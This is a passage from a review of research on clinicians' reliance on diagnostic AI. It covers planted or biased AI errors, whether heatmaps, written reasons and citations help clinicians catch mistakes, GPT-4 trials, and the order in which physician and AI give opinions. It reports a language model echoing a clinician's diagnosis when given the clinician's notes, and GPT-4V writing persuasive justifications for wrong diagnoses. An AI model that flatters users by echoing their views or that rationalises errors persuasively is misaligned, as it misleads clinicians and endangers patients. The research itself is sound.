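| Right | Wrong | 148 | 174 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 411 |

Participants abandoned 54% of their correct diagnoses when the AI contradicted them and 9% when it agreed. The 9% is probably ordinary inconsistency, which would mean that the AI's advice caused participants to abandon close to half of the correct diagnoses it contradicted.

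On the three images where the AI was wrong, 585 final answers were wrong, and 411 of them (70%) came from people who had been wrong before they saw its advice, so the advice did not cause most of these errors. Some of the 411 may still have been adopted from the AI, because there were three possible diagnoses and a participant could have switched from one wrong answer to another. The grid does not separate these people from those who had already chosen the AI's wrong answer.

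Participants corrected 44 of the 455 answers (10%) on which they and the AI were both wrong, about the same rate at which they abandoned right answers for no apparent reason. They seem to have noticed almost none of these mistakes, but people who look at the same picture twice within minutes might not notice many without an AI either. Like the melanoma data, these results don't show whether the AI's agreement kept participants from correcting the rest. Average confidence stayed at 3.2 out of 6 on the three images and rose from 4.0 to 4.3 on the others. The average for the three images combines answers the AI agreed with and answers it contradicted, so it could easily hide a rise in confidence in one group and a fall in the other.

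In nearly all of these experiments, the AI's error was unrelated to the clinician's opinion. The simulated consultations may be a partial exception. The assistant never received the physician's diagnosis, but it had only the information from the conversation, and the physician chose most of the questions. A physician who suspects a heart attack and asks only about the heart will give it facts that fit a heart attack. This could be one reason physicians who never saw the assistant's wrong suggestions made the same mistake in 40% of cases. Giving the assistant the full written case afterwards and counting how many of its wrong suggestions disappeared would show how often the physician's questions had caused them.

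## Whether explanations help clinicians catch the AI's errors

In most of the experiments with wrong advice, clinicians saw the AI's answer but no reason for it. An obvious remedy is to show an explanation, meaning anything displayed to justify the answer, such as a heatmap (a coloured overlay marking the parts of an image that most influenced the AI), a passage of written reasoning or a list of sources. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the US Food and Drug Administration, which oversees medical software, has asked developers to make a model's logic visible so that clinicians can review it.

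### Better judgment or more persuasion

*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model built to predict which intensive-care patients would die. A closer look showed that a priest's visit was one of its strong predictors. A doctor who knew this could discount the prediction on a ward where the priest visits everybody. In *Combining chest X-rays and electronic health record (EHR) data using machine learning* (2021), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported that their model focused on pacemakers when detecting heart failure. They suggested that clinicians might recognise such a shortcut and ignore the output.

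The rival prediction is that explanations make errors more persuasive. A clinician may be more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis when it comes with a plausible justification than when it appears alone.

If explanations improve clinicians' judgment, accuracy should rise whether the AI is right or wrong, but if they only make the AI more persuasive, accuracy should rise when it is right and fall when it is wrong. Average accuracy can't distinguish between these effects, because making a usually correct AI more persuasive also raises the average.

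### A biased model with its shortcut on display

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians catch the AI's errors in a randomized experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The vignettes described patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly cannot keep up with the body's needs. For each patient, clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (long-term lung damage) were causes. Accuracy was the share of these judgments that were right, not the share of patients who were fully diagnosed.

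Each clinician judged two vignettes alone and then six with an AI's predictions. MDedge adds that a ninth vignette came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Three of the six AI vignettes used a standard model, and the other three used one that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as very likely in anybody aged 80 or over. Another tended to find heart failure in overweight people, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). The researchers planted these errors without regard to what any clinician thought.

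The study randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see the AI's predictions alone and 226 to see them with heatmaps on the chest X-rays. When the model was biased, the heatmaps highlighted an irrelevant feature, such as low bone density in a patient over 80 or body fat in an overweight patient.

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from unaided, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
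| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model, prediction only | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model, prediction only | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Clinicians who saw heatmaps were slightly more accurate with both kinds of model, as we would expect if heatmaps improved their judgment a little. But the gain with the biased model was only 2.3 points (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the heatmaps may have had no effect, and they probably recovered no more than about two-thirds of the lost accuracy. There is also little sign that they made the biased model much more persuasive. Clinicians always saw the vignettes with AI after the unaided ones, so practice or fatigue could have affected the changes from their unaided scores, but the comparison between clinicians with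 and without heatmaps was randomized.

Jabbour attributes the result to the need for clinicians to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. In this experiment, a clinician had to notice that the heatmap highlighted fat or bone, work out that the model was reacting to weight or age, and decide that this was a bad reason for its diagnosis. The heatmap helps only with the first step. The last step is hard because heart failure is more common in obese people and pneumonia in the very old, so a sensible doctor would also consider these features. The biased models gave them far too much weight. Researchers can see this by examining hundreds of predictions, but a clinician sees one patient at a time.

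### Heatmaps that halved the errors

Heatmaps did much better in a 2026 mammogram experiment by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six breast radiologists read 200 examinations three times, at least a month apart, first alone, then with an AI's suspicion rating, and finally with both the rating and a heatmap. The researchers had secretly moved 30% of the AI's ratings up or down by one category.

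When the radiologists saw an altered rating before forming their own opinion, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases without heatmaps and 32 of 180 with them. When they rated the images first, they changed a correct rating to the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 cases without heatmaps and 31 of 180 with them. Their accuracy on the unaltered cases rose from 86.2% unaided to 90.1% with the AI and heatmaps, so they did not simply become suspicious of the AI.

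These results are consistent with heatmaps helping radiologists catch the AI's errors, but the heatmaps always came last. The radiologists had already read the same images twice and worked with an AI that was often wrong, so they may have learned to check it. Nobody read the images a third time without heatmaps, so the experiment can't separate the effect of this learning from that of the heatmaps. The trend with experience is also weak evidence, because there were only two radiologists at each level. The least experienced pair followed the altered ratings in 41.7% of cases without heatmaps and 20.0% with them, and the most experienced pair still went wrong in about one case in six.

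The way the researchers planted the errors may matter even more. They altered the rating after the AI had analysed the image, and the heatmap seems to have come from the original analysis. A radiologist might therefore have noticed that the rating did not fit the heatmap. Real errors don't provide this clue, because the same faulty analysis produces both the rating and the heatmap. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, the heatmaps came from the model that had made the mistake, and they helped much less.

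Other experiments have used explanations that no AI produced. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a 2023 mammography pilot, a senior radiologist drew the heatmaps by hand, marking the areas most likely to look abnormal. Clinicians may find an expert's drawing easier to understand than a real model's heatmap, so results from such studies may not apply to the software that hospitals buy.

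### Fluent reasons for a diagnosis

Written reasons need less interpretation than heatmaps, which could make them easier to check or just easier to believe. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature Medicine* published under a different title in August 2026, compared written reasons with other explanations. In the first of two experiments, 623 people without medical training each judged whether 12 photographs showed a melanoma or an ordinary mole, with and without help from a real image-reading AI. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI would be right about ten and wrong about two.

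Participants were randomly assigned to see the AI's diagnosis and confidence alone, or with a heatmap, similar pictures with the same diagnosis, or a paragraph of reasons. GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, wrote the paragraphs to justify whatever diagnosis a separate image-reading AI had made. In one case, the image-reading AI mistook an unusual mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V's paragraph matched the mole's features to the standard warning signs of melanoma.

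Laypeople's results fit the rival prediction. When the AI was right, their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points with the written reasons and by 8.6 with the diagnosis alone. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1 points with the reasons and by 14.6 without them. The effects of heatmaps and similar pictures were in between in both cases. The advantage of written reasons over the other explanations was most noticeable when dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor.

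The written reasons still produced the largest average gain (7.7 points, against 4.8 for the diagnosis alone) because the AI was right 83% of the time. If the effects stayed the same with a less accurate AI, written reasons would beat the diagnosis alone on average as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. Someone who looked only at the average would therefore choose written reasons, the explanation that misled people most when the AI was wrong.

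In the second experiment, which had a harder task, 153 primary care physicians saw a photograph of a skin condition and typed up to three possible diagnoses. Their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without the AI and about 33% of the time with it, and the AI's wrong answers had almost no effect on their accuracy. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from lead author Orson Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, describes expertise as a firewall. According to Xu, an expert can check the AI's reasons against what she already knows, while a novice may treat those reasons as evidence.

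The explanation is plausible, but the physicians were right about only one photograph in nine, so they could hardly do worse when the AI was wrong. They also ended up far less accurate than the AI, which was right in roughly 79% of cases, so they must have not used much of its correct advice. They may therefore have seemed resistant to bad advice because they seldom took any advice.

Xu and colleagues tried to account for the difficulty of the task by giving it to 320 medical students, who appeared more deferential than the physicians. However, participants counted as deferential if they misread every image that the AI got wrong. A physician who ignored the AI completely and had an 11.5% chance of a right answer would meet this definition about three-quarters of the time, and a student who knew less would meet it more often. Some of the difference between students and physicians may therefore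 be due to knowledge.

Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that clinicians did best with the AI's prediction alone. The physicians' accuracy rose an estimated 8.1 percentage points more with the bare diagnosis than with written reasons, but the confidence interval ran from 20.7 points in favour of the bare diagnosis to 4.4 points in favour of the reasons. The reasons may still have helped physicians judge when they were right, since the correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written reasons and 0.08 without AI. Physicians who can judge this know which patients to refer to a specialist, even if their first diagnoses are no better.

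### One diagnosis argued in steps, or five in a list

The form of the written explanation also matters, according to *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks et al., 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases, each with a short description and one or two scans. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in place, and GPT-4 was not given the radiologists' opinions.

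| GPT-4's output | Its first diagnosis was right | Radiologists' gain over working alone (95% confidence interval) | Radiologists matched it when it was right | Radiologists matched it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no reasoning | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
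| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

(Where the table gives a range, its two ends are the rates for outputs with sound and with faulty explanations.)

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but their data support this only in comparison with the ranked list. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw a diagnosis with almost no reasoning. The step-by-step group did better mainly because they agreed more often when GPT-4 was right. GPT-4 was also right about one more case in that format, but the group's advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

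The radiologists do not seem to have examined the reasoning closely. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, those in the step-by-step group agreed with it 94.0% of the time if the explanation contained mistakes and 90.8% of the time if it did not. They may have recognised the right diagnosis from the scan, in which case a faulty explanation would hardly matter. But if they used the explanation to judge the diagnosis, its mistakes should have made them agree less often.

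The result for the ranked list is surprising because doctors learn to list alternatives to guard against anchoring. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so radiologists stop considering others. They did not test this explanation, and the first diagnosis on their list was also wrong more often than the diagnoses in the other outputs, and on different cases. None of the radiologists recorded a diagnosis before seeing GPT-4's, so the matches include mistakes they would have made anyway.

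### Citations and the answers they seem to support

A clinician can check a cited source without trusting the model's account of its own reasoning. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied how physicians use such sources. Their assistant, CORA, searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, then answers a question and shows the passages it used. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. For each question, they then saw CORA's answer, rated whether each passage supported it, and kept or changed their own answer. CORA's mistakes were not planted by the researchers, and it saw only the questions, not the physicians' answers.

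Accuracy over the 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Their ratings of the passages were strongly related to whether they changed their minds.

| Situation | At least one passage seemed to support CORA's answer | No passage seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | Corrected 93 of 121 (76.9%) | Corrected 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
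| Physician right, CORA wrong | Kept 8 of 23 right answers (34.8%) | Kept 23 of 25 right answers (92.0%) |
| Both wrong | Corrected 0 of 23 | Corrected 0 of 21 |

Apparent support made physicians more likely to move towards CORA's answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. The counts of right answers kept are small, but the gap between the shares kept with and without apparent support is too large to attribute to chance. The confidence intervals are 17% to 53% with it and 79% to 100% without it.

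It is less certain that seemingly supportive passages caused physicians to switch, because the study did not randomize how supportive the passages seemed. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already doubted her own answer might have read a passage generously and then switched, so doubt could have caused both the rating and the switch. Physicians were told to rate the support separately from whether they thought the answer was right, but they may not have managed to do this. Chanda, Wies and colleagues also cite research in which citations raised trust in a language model's answers even when the citations were randomly selected. This suggests that the presence of sources alone can persuade, though the participants were not experts and reported trust instead of making diagnoses.

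False confirmations fall in the bottom row of the table, where the physician and CORA were both wrong. None of these 44 answers ended up right. The two may have chosen different wrong options, since the questions had several. These shared errors made up about a third of the 128 final errors, similar to the melanoma experiment. The largest group, 61 errors, again came from physicians who kept a wrong answer although CORA was right. In 21 of the shared errors, physicians found no support for CORA's answer, which could have warned them about their own if they had given the same one. As in the melanoma experiment, no group reconsidered the questions without the AI.

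### Trust is a poor measure of success

Developers often add explanations to win clinicians' trust. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* summarises a review by Rosenbacke and colleagues that found mixed effects. Clear, concise and clinically relevant explanations can increase trust, while confusing or demanding ones can leave it unchanged or reduce it. In melanoma diagnosis, Chanda and colleagues found that explanations raised trust and confidence but did not significantly raise accuracy. A later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found a significant gain in accuracy over the AI's predictions alone.

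Trust in an automated system tends to fall quickly once it makes errors, and *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* notes that well-designed explanations may partly make up for this loss. If the AI is unreliable, this would be a disadvantage, because clinicians' reduced trust was protecting their patients. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust was well matched to the AI's competence. In three of these 11, clinicians still sometimes relied on the AI too much, particularly when its explanations were very reassuring or time was short. In the review by Jackson and colleagues, whether the AI was right and what clinicians already thought of AI had more consistent effects than whether it gave explanations.

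### When an explanation exposes a mistake

An explanation can expose an error only if it looks different when the AI is wrong. The setup nearly guaranteed that GPT-4V's paragraphs about skin photographs would not, because GPT-4V wrote a justification for any diagnosis it received. The heatmaps in the mammogram experiment may have looked different only because the researchers had altered the ratings.

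CORA's citations were only partly useful for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Three physicians rated the cited passages for each of 192 questions. Based on the published percentages, a majority found support for 143 of CORA's 168 right answers (85%) and 11 of its 24 wrong ones (46%). Before checking the citations, the odds that an answer was right were 7 to 1. By Bayes' rule, finding support raises the odds to 13 to 1, and finding none lowers them to about 2 to 1. A lack of support is therefore a much stronger signal than its presence. A physician would learn more by checking whether citations fail to support an answer than by looking to them for reassurance, but would still miss nearly half of CORA's mistakes.

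Clinicians must also be able to recognise when an explanation reveals an error. The heatmaps in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment contained evidence of the model's bias, but few clinicians seem to have been able to use it. Where a model's weak predictions are hard to spot, software can withhold them instead of explaining them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias* (2025) found that this reduced the overall harm but led to more false negatives (missed conditions).

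An explanation is least likely to help when the AI shares the clinician's mistake, because the explanation will usually consist of facts she has already accepted. Suppose the emergency physician asks an AI why it thinks her patient is having a heart attack. It can answer that he smokes, that his father had a heart attack at 60, and that his troponin is high. She already knows all of this. The difference in blood pressure between his arms should change her mind, but an explanation of why he is having a heart attack would not mention it.

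## Why access to a language model often improved diagnosis little

In the experiments on explanations, the researchers had usually prepared the AI's answer in advance. A physician who opens ChatGPT has to choose what to type, judge the reply and decide how to use it. Goh and colleagues tested this kind of open access in late 2023. Physicians who could consult GPT-4 scored about the same as those who could not, and GPT-4 alone scored much higher than either group.

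### The 2023 diagnosis trial

Goh and colleagues recruited 50 US physicians by email from Stanford, the University of Virginia and Beth Israel Deaconess, an academic hospital in Boston. Twenty-six were fully trained attendings and 24 were residents still in training. Nearly all worked in internal medicine. Each had one hour and could use any ordinary resource, such as Google or the clinical reference UpToDate, but only the 25 physicians randomly assigned to GPT-4 could use a language model, and they were not taught how to prompt it.

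Four of the researchers chose six vignettes from a bank of 105 that dates from a 1994 study of diagnostic software. The cases describe real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have been trained on them. The researchers avoided very rare diseases and cases with few plausible diagnoses. They also replaced terms that would give away the diagnosis, describing "livedo reticularis" as a purple, red, lacy rash. Physicians wrote their answers in a grid that followed the 19-point rubric. Two graders scored each grid without knowing the physician's group and met to settle any difference of more than 10%.

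The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). As Sánchez observes, this interval excludes a large benefit but not a modest one. Physicians with GPT-4 spent a median of 519 seconds on each case and those without it spent 565, a difference that could also be due to chance.

The researchers then gave GPT-4 the vignettes and the questions, using a prompt they had refined over several attempts. It scored a median of 92%, 16 points above the physicians who worked without it. The confidence interval for that gap is wide, from 2 to 30 points, because GPT-4 completed the six cases only three times.

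### How a model can outscore the physicians using it

A physician with an adviser that scores 92% can score only 76% herself, and a simple example shows how she can lose much of the adviser's advantage. Suppose she diagnoses 50 of 100 patients correctly on her own and a model diagnoses 80 correctly. Both are right about 45 patients, only the model is right about 35, only she is right about 5, and both are wrong about 15. She would reach 85 if she could always tell which of them was right.

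Suppose she responds to disagreement as the clinicians in the melanoma experiment did, who accepted 55% of the AI's corrections and gave up 44% of the right answers it contradicted. She would correct about 19 mistakes, lose about 2 right answers and finish with 67 right. That is a large improvement, but she is still 13 patients behind the model because she rejected 16 of its corrections and caught only 3 of its errors. To beat the model, she would have to reject more of its wrong answers than its right ones, which is hard when it makes few errors. In *RareLens* (2026), a study of rare-disease diagnosis, assisted physicians also improved but stayed below the model. The paper cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which combinations of people and AI were, on average, less accurate than the better of the two alone, and the shortfall was largest where the AI was stronger.

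The rubric probably widened the gap between GPT-4 and the physicians in the diagnosis trial. The gap of 16 percentage points is about three of the rubric's 19 points. The final diagnosis is worth only two, so it could not account for the whole gap even if GPT-4 had always been right and the physicians always wrong. Most of the points are for listing findings that support or count against each diagnosis. GPT-4 can fill in every box in seconds, while a physician with about nine minutes per case may know more than she types. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how completely the answers were written out.

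### Patient management and chest pain

*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a second trial by the same group, this time on management, which covers choices about tests, treatment and follow-up. The group randomly assigned 92 physicians from the same three institutions to GPT-4 plus ordinary resources or to ordinary resources alone. Each physician worked through up to five cases adapted from a medical podcast. The facts arrived in stages, and physicians could not change earlier answers. An expert panel wrote a rubric for each case and gave credit for every reasonable answer, so a score of 40% is not a failing mark.

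In the published version, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), physicians with GPT-4 averaged 43.0% and those without it 35.7%, an adjusted gain of 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, so this time physicians using it did almost as well as the model alone. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case than physicians without it. The gain was 5.4 points after adjusting for that time and 3.7 after adjusting for the length of their answers. Longer answers may be more thorough or merely wordier, and wrong suggestions lost no marks under the rubric. Raters found little difference in possible harm between the groups, with possible severe harm in 7.7% of answers with GPT-4 and 7.5% without it.

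The diagnosis and management trials do not show that GPT-4 helps with management but not with diagnosis. In the management trial, the gain was largest on the questions about diagnosis, at 12.1 points. The two trials' main gains differ by 4.5 points, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in five. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, lists the tasks, the available information, the scoring and how physicians used the model as possible reasons for the contrast.

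Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, recorded what physicians thought before they saw any advice. Fifty physicians watched an actor play a patient who felt tired and short of breath after a walk and whose father had had a heart attack. They answered four multiple-choice questions and could revise each answer after consulting GPT-4. For two questions they read a reply the researchers had generated beforehand, and for the other two they chatted with the model freely.

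Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw a white male actor and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black female actor. The researchers randomized only the actor, and every physician got GPT-4's advice, so the study cannot separate the effect of the advice from that of a second look at the case. The researchers also described the heart tracing to GPT-4 in words, including a subtle abnormality that some physicians missed in the image. The researchers doubt that this help mattered, since the patient's risk category would have been the same without the abnormality.

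Only 12% of the physicians initially gave the right answer, which was to send the patient to the emergency department with a full dose of aspirin, while 62% chose a stress test within two or three days. Much of the improvement came on this question, where GPT-4's prepared reply recommended the emergency department. When the researchers repeated the prompts on versions of ChatGPT available in May 2024, the model sometimes recommended the stress test instead. That reply would have matched most of these physicians' initial mistake, even though the model had not seen their answers.

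### Trials with larger gains

Several later trials found much larger effects. The first three rows below show rubric scores, and the last shows the share of cases in which physicians named the right disease.

| Trial | Model | Physicians without it | Physicians with it | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, United States | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Management, United States | GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
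| Diagnosis after AI training, Pakistan | GPT-4o | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% |
| Rare diseases, 28 hospitals | RaDaR | 28.0% | 49.4% | 67% on other records |

The trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, ran from December 2024 to May 2025. Fifty-eight physicians completed it, with 75 minutes for up to six vignettes. GPT-4o raised scores by an adjusted 27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2) without lengthening the time per case. According to LUMS, the lead researcher's university in Lahore, every participant had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to recognise AI errors. GPT-4o alone still outscored the physicians using it on average, but the physicians did better in 31% of cases. Those cases involved warning signs and context that GPT-4o seems to have missed.

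The course may have helped, but the trial could not test this because both groups took it. The trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), lists access to ChatGPT-4o as the treatment. The most obvious difference from the American diagnosis trial is that physicians working without a model scored 42.6% in Pakistan and 74% in the United States. Different vignettes or stricter graders might explain part of that difference. The lower starting point does not fully explain the larger gain in Pakistan, because physicians there closed about 70% of the gap between the unaided scores and the model's, while the Americans closed about an eighth.

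In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested RaDaR, a fairly small model they had trained on about 154,000 real and synthetic case descriptions. Seventy-six physicians each diagnosed five cases from their own specialty unaided, then tried again with either internet search or internet search plus RaDaR. Accuracy rose from 11.5% to 28.0% with search alone and from 13.3% to 49.4% with search plus RaDaR. Searching and thinking again probably accounted for 16 or 17 of the RaDaR group's 36 points of improvement, all of which the researchers might have credited to RaDaR without the search-only group. After assistance, the RaDaR group was 21.4 points more accurate than the search-only group (11.2 to 31.7), with no increase in time.

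Physicians using RaDaR were also more often confident in a wrong diagnosis. Among wrong diagnoses, physicians reported high or very high confidence in 65.9% with RaDaR and 27.1% without it. The RaDaR group made fewer mistakes, so the share of all cases is a fairer comparison. Confident errors made up about 39 of 200 cases (20%) without RaDaR and about 60 of 180 (33%) with it. This is a drawback to the gain in accuracy, because a physician who is confident in a wrong diagnosis may stop testing for alternatives.

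In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), 68 students diagnosed three vignettes on joint and immune diseases. Students with ChatGPT-4o put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it, and did better than ChatGPT-4o alone. People can therefore improve on a model's diagnoses, though three vignettes are a narrow test.

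The older results are limited evidence of how good the advice could be now, because GPT-4 is more than three years old. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, a 2026 study in *Science* by Brodeur and colleagues found that a newer model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis at triage in 67.1% of 76 emergency cases, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for physicians. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, October 2026) reported that Microsoft's system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. Better models seem to help their users. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic physicians saw suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-career physicians and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. The study had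 no group that reconsidered the cases without the model, and the search group in the RaDaR trial shows how much such a group can matter.

*AI Consilium* (2026) reports that meta-analyses published that year found that clinicians with a language model outperform clinicians alone on several measures of diagnosis. The size of the benefit varies with the model, the study design and the type of case, and the risk of publication bias is substantial. If journals are more likely to publish trials with large gains, the pooled average will be too high.

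### Whether physicians asked the wrong questions

Sánchez lists three explanations for the small gain in the diagnosis trial: physicians may have prompted GPT-4 ineffectively, anchored on the first list of diagnoses, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted that list. The trial tested none of them. The chat transcripts do rule out the simplest explanation, that physicians ignored GPT-4. All 22 surviving transcripts show the physician using it, and technical problems destroyed the other three.

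Weak prompting is a plausible explanation, because the researchers gave GPT-4 the whole vignette with carefully worded instructions, while the physicians had an empty chat box and a fifth of them had never used ChatGPT. Physicians who used ChatGPT more than once a month gained 5 points and the others lost half a point, but the intervals around both figures are wide enough that the groups may not really differ. The management trial is evidence against prompting as a general explanation, because its physicians received only basic instruction and still matched the model.

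Two trials from Pakistan suggest that physicians using GPT-4o scored below the model alone largely because they had trouble getting good answers from it. In the first, physicians who wrote their own prompts scored 71.4%, about 11.5 points below GPT-4o alone. In the later planted-error trial, whose physicians had also taken a 20-hour course, those who were given GPT-4o's recommendations without planted errors averaged 84.9%, roughly what the model alone had scored in the first trial. This comparison is only suggestive, because it is between separate groups of physicians who may have seen different vignettes. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners* reports higher scores with AI after a tailored course, but the study had no control group and its volunteers may have been unusually keen on AI.

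Physicians who prompt well may also ask questions that are too narrow. In the chest-pain study, many physicians pasted in the vignette or the question, but others asked about guidelines or the evidence for a particular drug, as they might have asked a search engine. A model that receives only a question about one drug has no information with which to suggest a different disease. If the physicians in the diagnosis trial used GPT-4 this way, we would expect it to add little to Google and UpToDate, which both groups had. The RaDaR trial shows how much a model can add to search when it is built to work from the case itself. However, we don't know how common search-style use was in the diagnosis trial, because Goh, Bunning and colleagues published the kinds of question physicians asked but not how often they asked them, and those questions were about treatment.

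### Whether physicians refused to revise or had no reason to

The chest-pain study is the best evidence that physicians don't generally refuse to change their minds, since they improved most on the question that 88% of them had got wrong. In the study of CORA, the assistant that cites its sources, Chanda and colleagues found that physicians adopted 64% of the correct answers that contradicted their own. If physicians in the diagnosis trial had been equally willing, and had seen what GPT-4 could produce, they should have closed more than half of the 16-point gap between unaided physicians and GPT-4, but they gained only two points. Either they were much less willing to change their answers than physicians elsewhere, or many of them never saw GPT-4's best answer. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because the upper end of the confidence interval, a gain of 8 points, would close half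 the gap. It is also easier to switch a multiple-choice answer than to rewrite a grid.

Agreement from the model could produce the same small gain even if physicians were willing to change their minds. If a physician types her own list of diagnoses and GPT-4 returns much the same list, she has no reason to revise it, and the model's accuracy when given only the case does not help her. Lopez and colleagues showed that a clinician's notes can lead GPT-4o to repeat the clinician's diagnoses. In the chest-pain study, one physician wrote that a certain drug was contraindicated and asked, "is this correct?", a question that invites agreement. However, GPT-4's prepared replies in that study could not repeat a physician's views, because the researchers had generated them from the vignette alone.

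The confident errors in the RaDaR trial could have occurred because the model sometimes endorsed a physician's mistake, or because physicians adopted RaDaR's own mistakes and trusted them. Chen and colleagues did not separate these errors by whether RaDaR agreed with the physician's first diagnosis, so their results fit both explanations. In the Stanford workflow trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians and the AI assessed each case separately before combining their views. Clinicians gained 7 to 10 points, but the design changed the prompting as well as the order of opinions.

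Reviewing Goh and colleagues' 22 transcripts could separate these causes better than any of the published scores. For each case in which the physician chose the wrong final diagnosis, a reviewer would check whether GPT-4 had named the right one. If it had, the physician rejected or overlooked it. If it had not, the reviewer would delete the physician's opinions from the messages, leave the facts, and run them again several times on the same version of GPT-4. If the right diagnosis then appeared, the physician's opinions had steered the model towards agreement. If it was still missing, the physician had probably left out a decisive fact or never asked for a diagnosis.

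## Whether the clinician or the AI should give the first opinion

Deleting a physician's opinions from a transcript shows afterwards whether they steered the model. A hospital could also prevent the steering by deciding who gives an opinion first and who sees it. Suppose the emergency physician has an assistant that can read her chest-pain patient's chart. If the assistant goes first and ranks heart attack at the top, she may anchor on that answer. In *Do as AI say*, physicians often failed to dismiss wrong advice, and the researchers suggest that the advice may have anchored them and led them to look for features that fit it. If she goes first and types "probably a heart attack", her view is free of the AI's influence, but the assistant may echo it.

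A sealed design would avoid both problems. The clinician records her diagnosis, the assistant analyses the chart without seeing her diagnosis, and the software then reveals the two opinions together. She may still stick to her initial diagnosis, though, and the assistant won't have any facts she left out of the chart.

If the AI gives its opinion first, the physician may anchor on it, which hurts patients when the AI is wrong and helps them when the AI is right and the physician would have been wrong. If the physician goes first, the AI may echo her diagnosis, which hurts patients when she is wrong because she doesn't hear an objection she needed. The best order therefore depends partly on how accurate the AI is.

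### One assistant, two orders

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested the same assistant giving its opinion before the physician's and after it. The trial included seventy US physicians, nearly all of them internists and 39 of them residents. They had one hour for up to six vignettes. The vignettes and the 19-point rubric were the same ones Goh and colleagues used. The assistant was GPT-4 with a long system prompt. A facilitator showed everyone how to paste in the whole vignette, so they didn't have to write their own prompts.

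In the AI-first group, 27 physicians read the assistant's analysis before writing their own. In the physician-first group, 43 physicians wrote full answers using ordinary resources such as UpToDate, pasted them into the assistant with the vignette, and then kept or revised them after reading its reply. The reply listed five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps, while physicians had to give three of each. It also included a table showing which diagnoses came from the physician, the AI or both, with a short criticism of each. The AI-first group could also ask for this table, and both groups could keep chatting with the assistant.

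| | Average score | Gain over unaided physicians, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians unaided | 75% | |
| Physician first | 82% | 6.8 (4.0 to 9.6) |
| AI first | 85% | 9.9 (4.7 to 15) |
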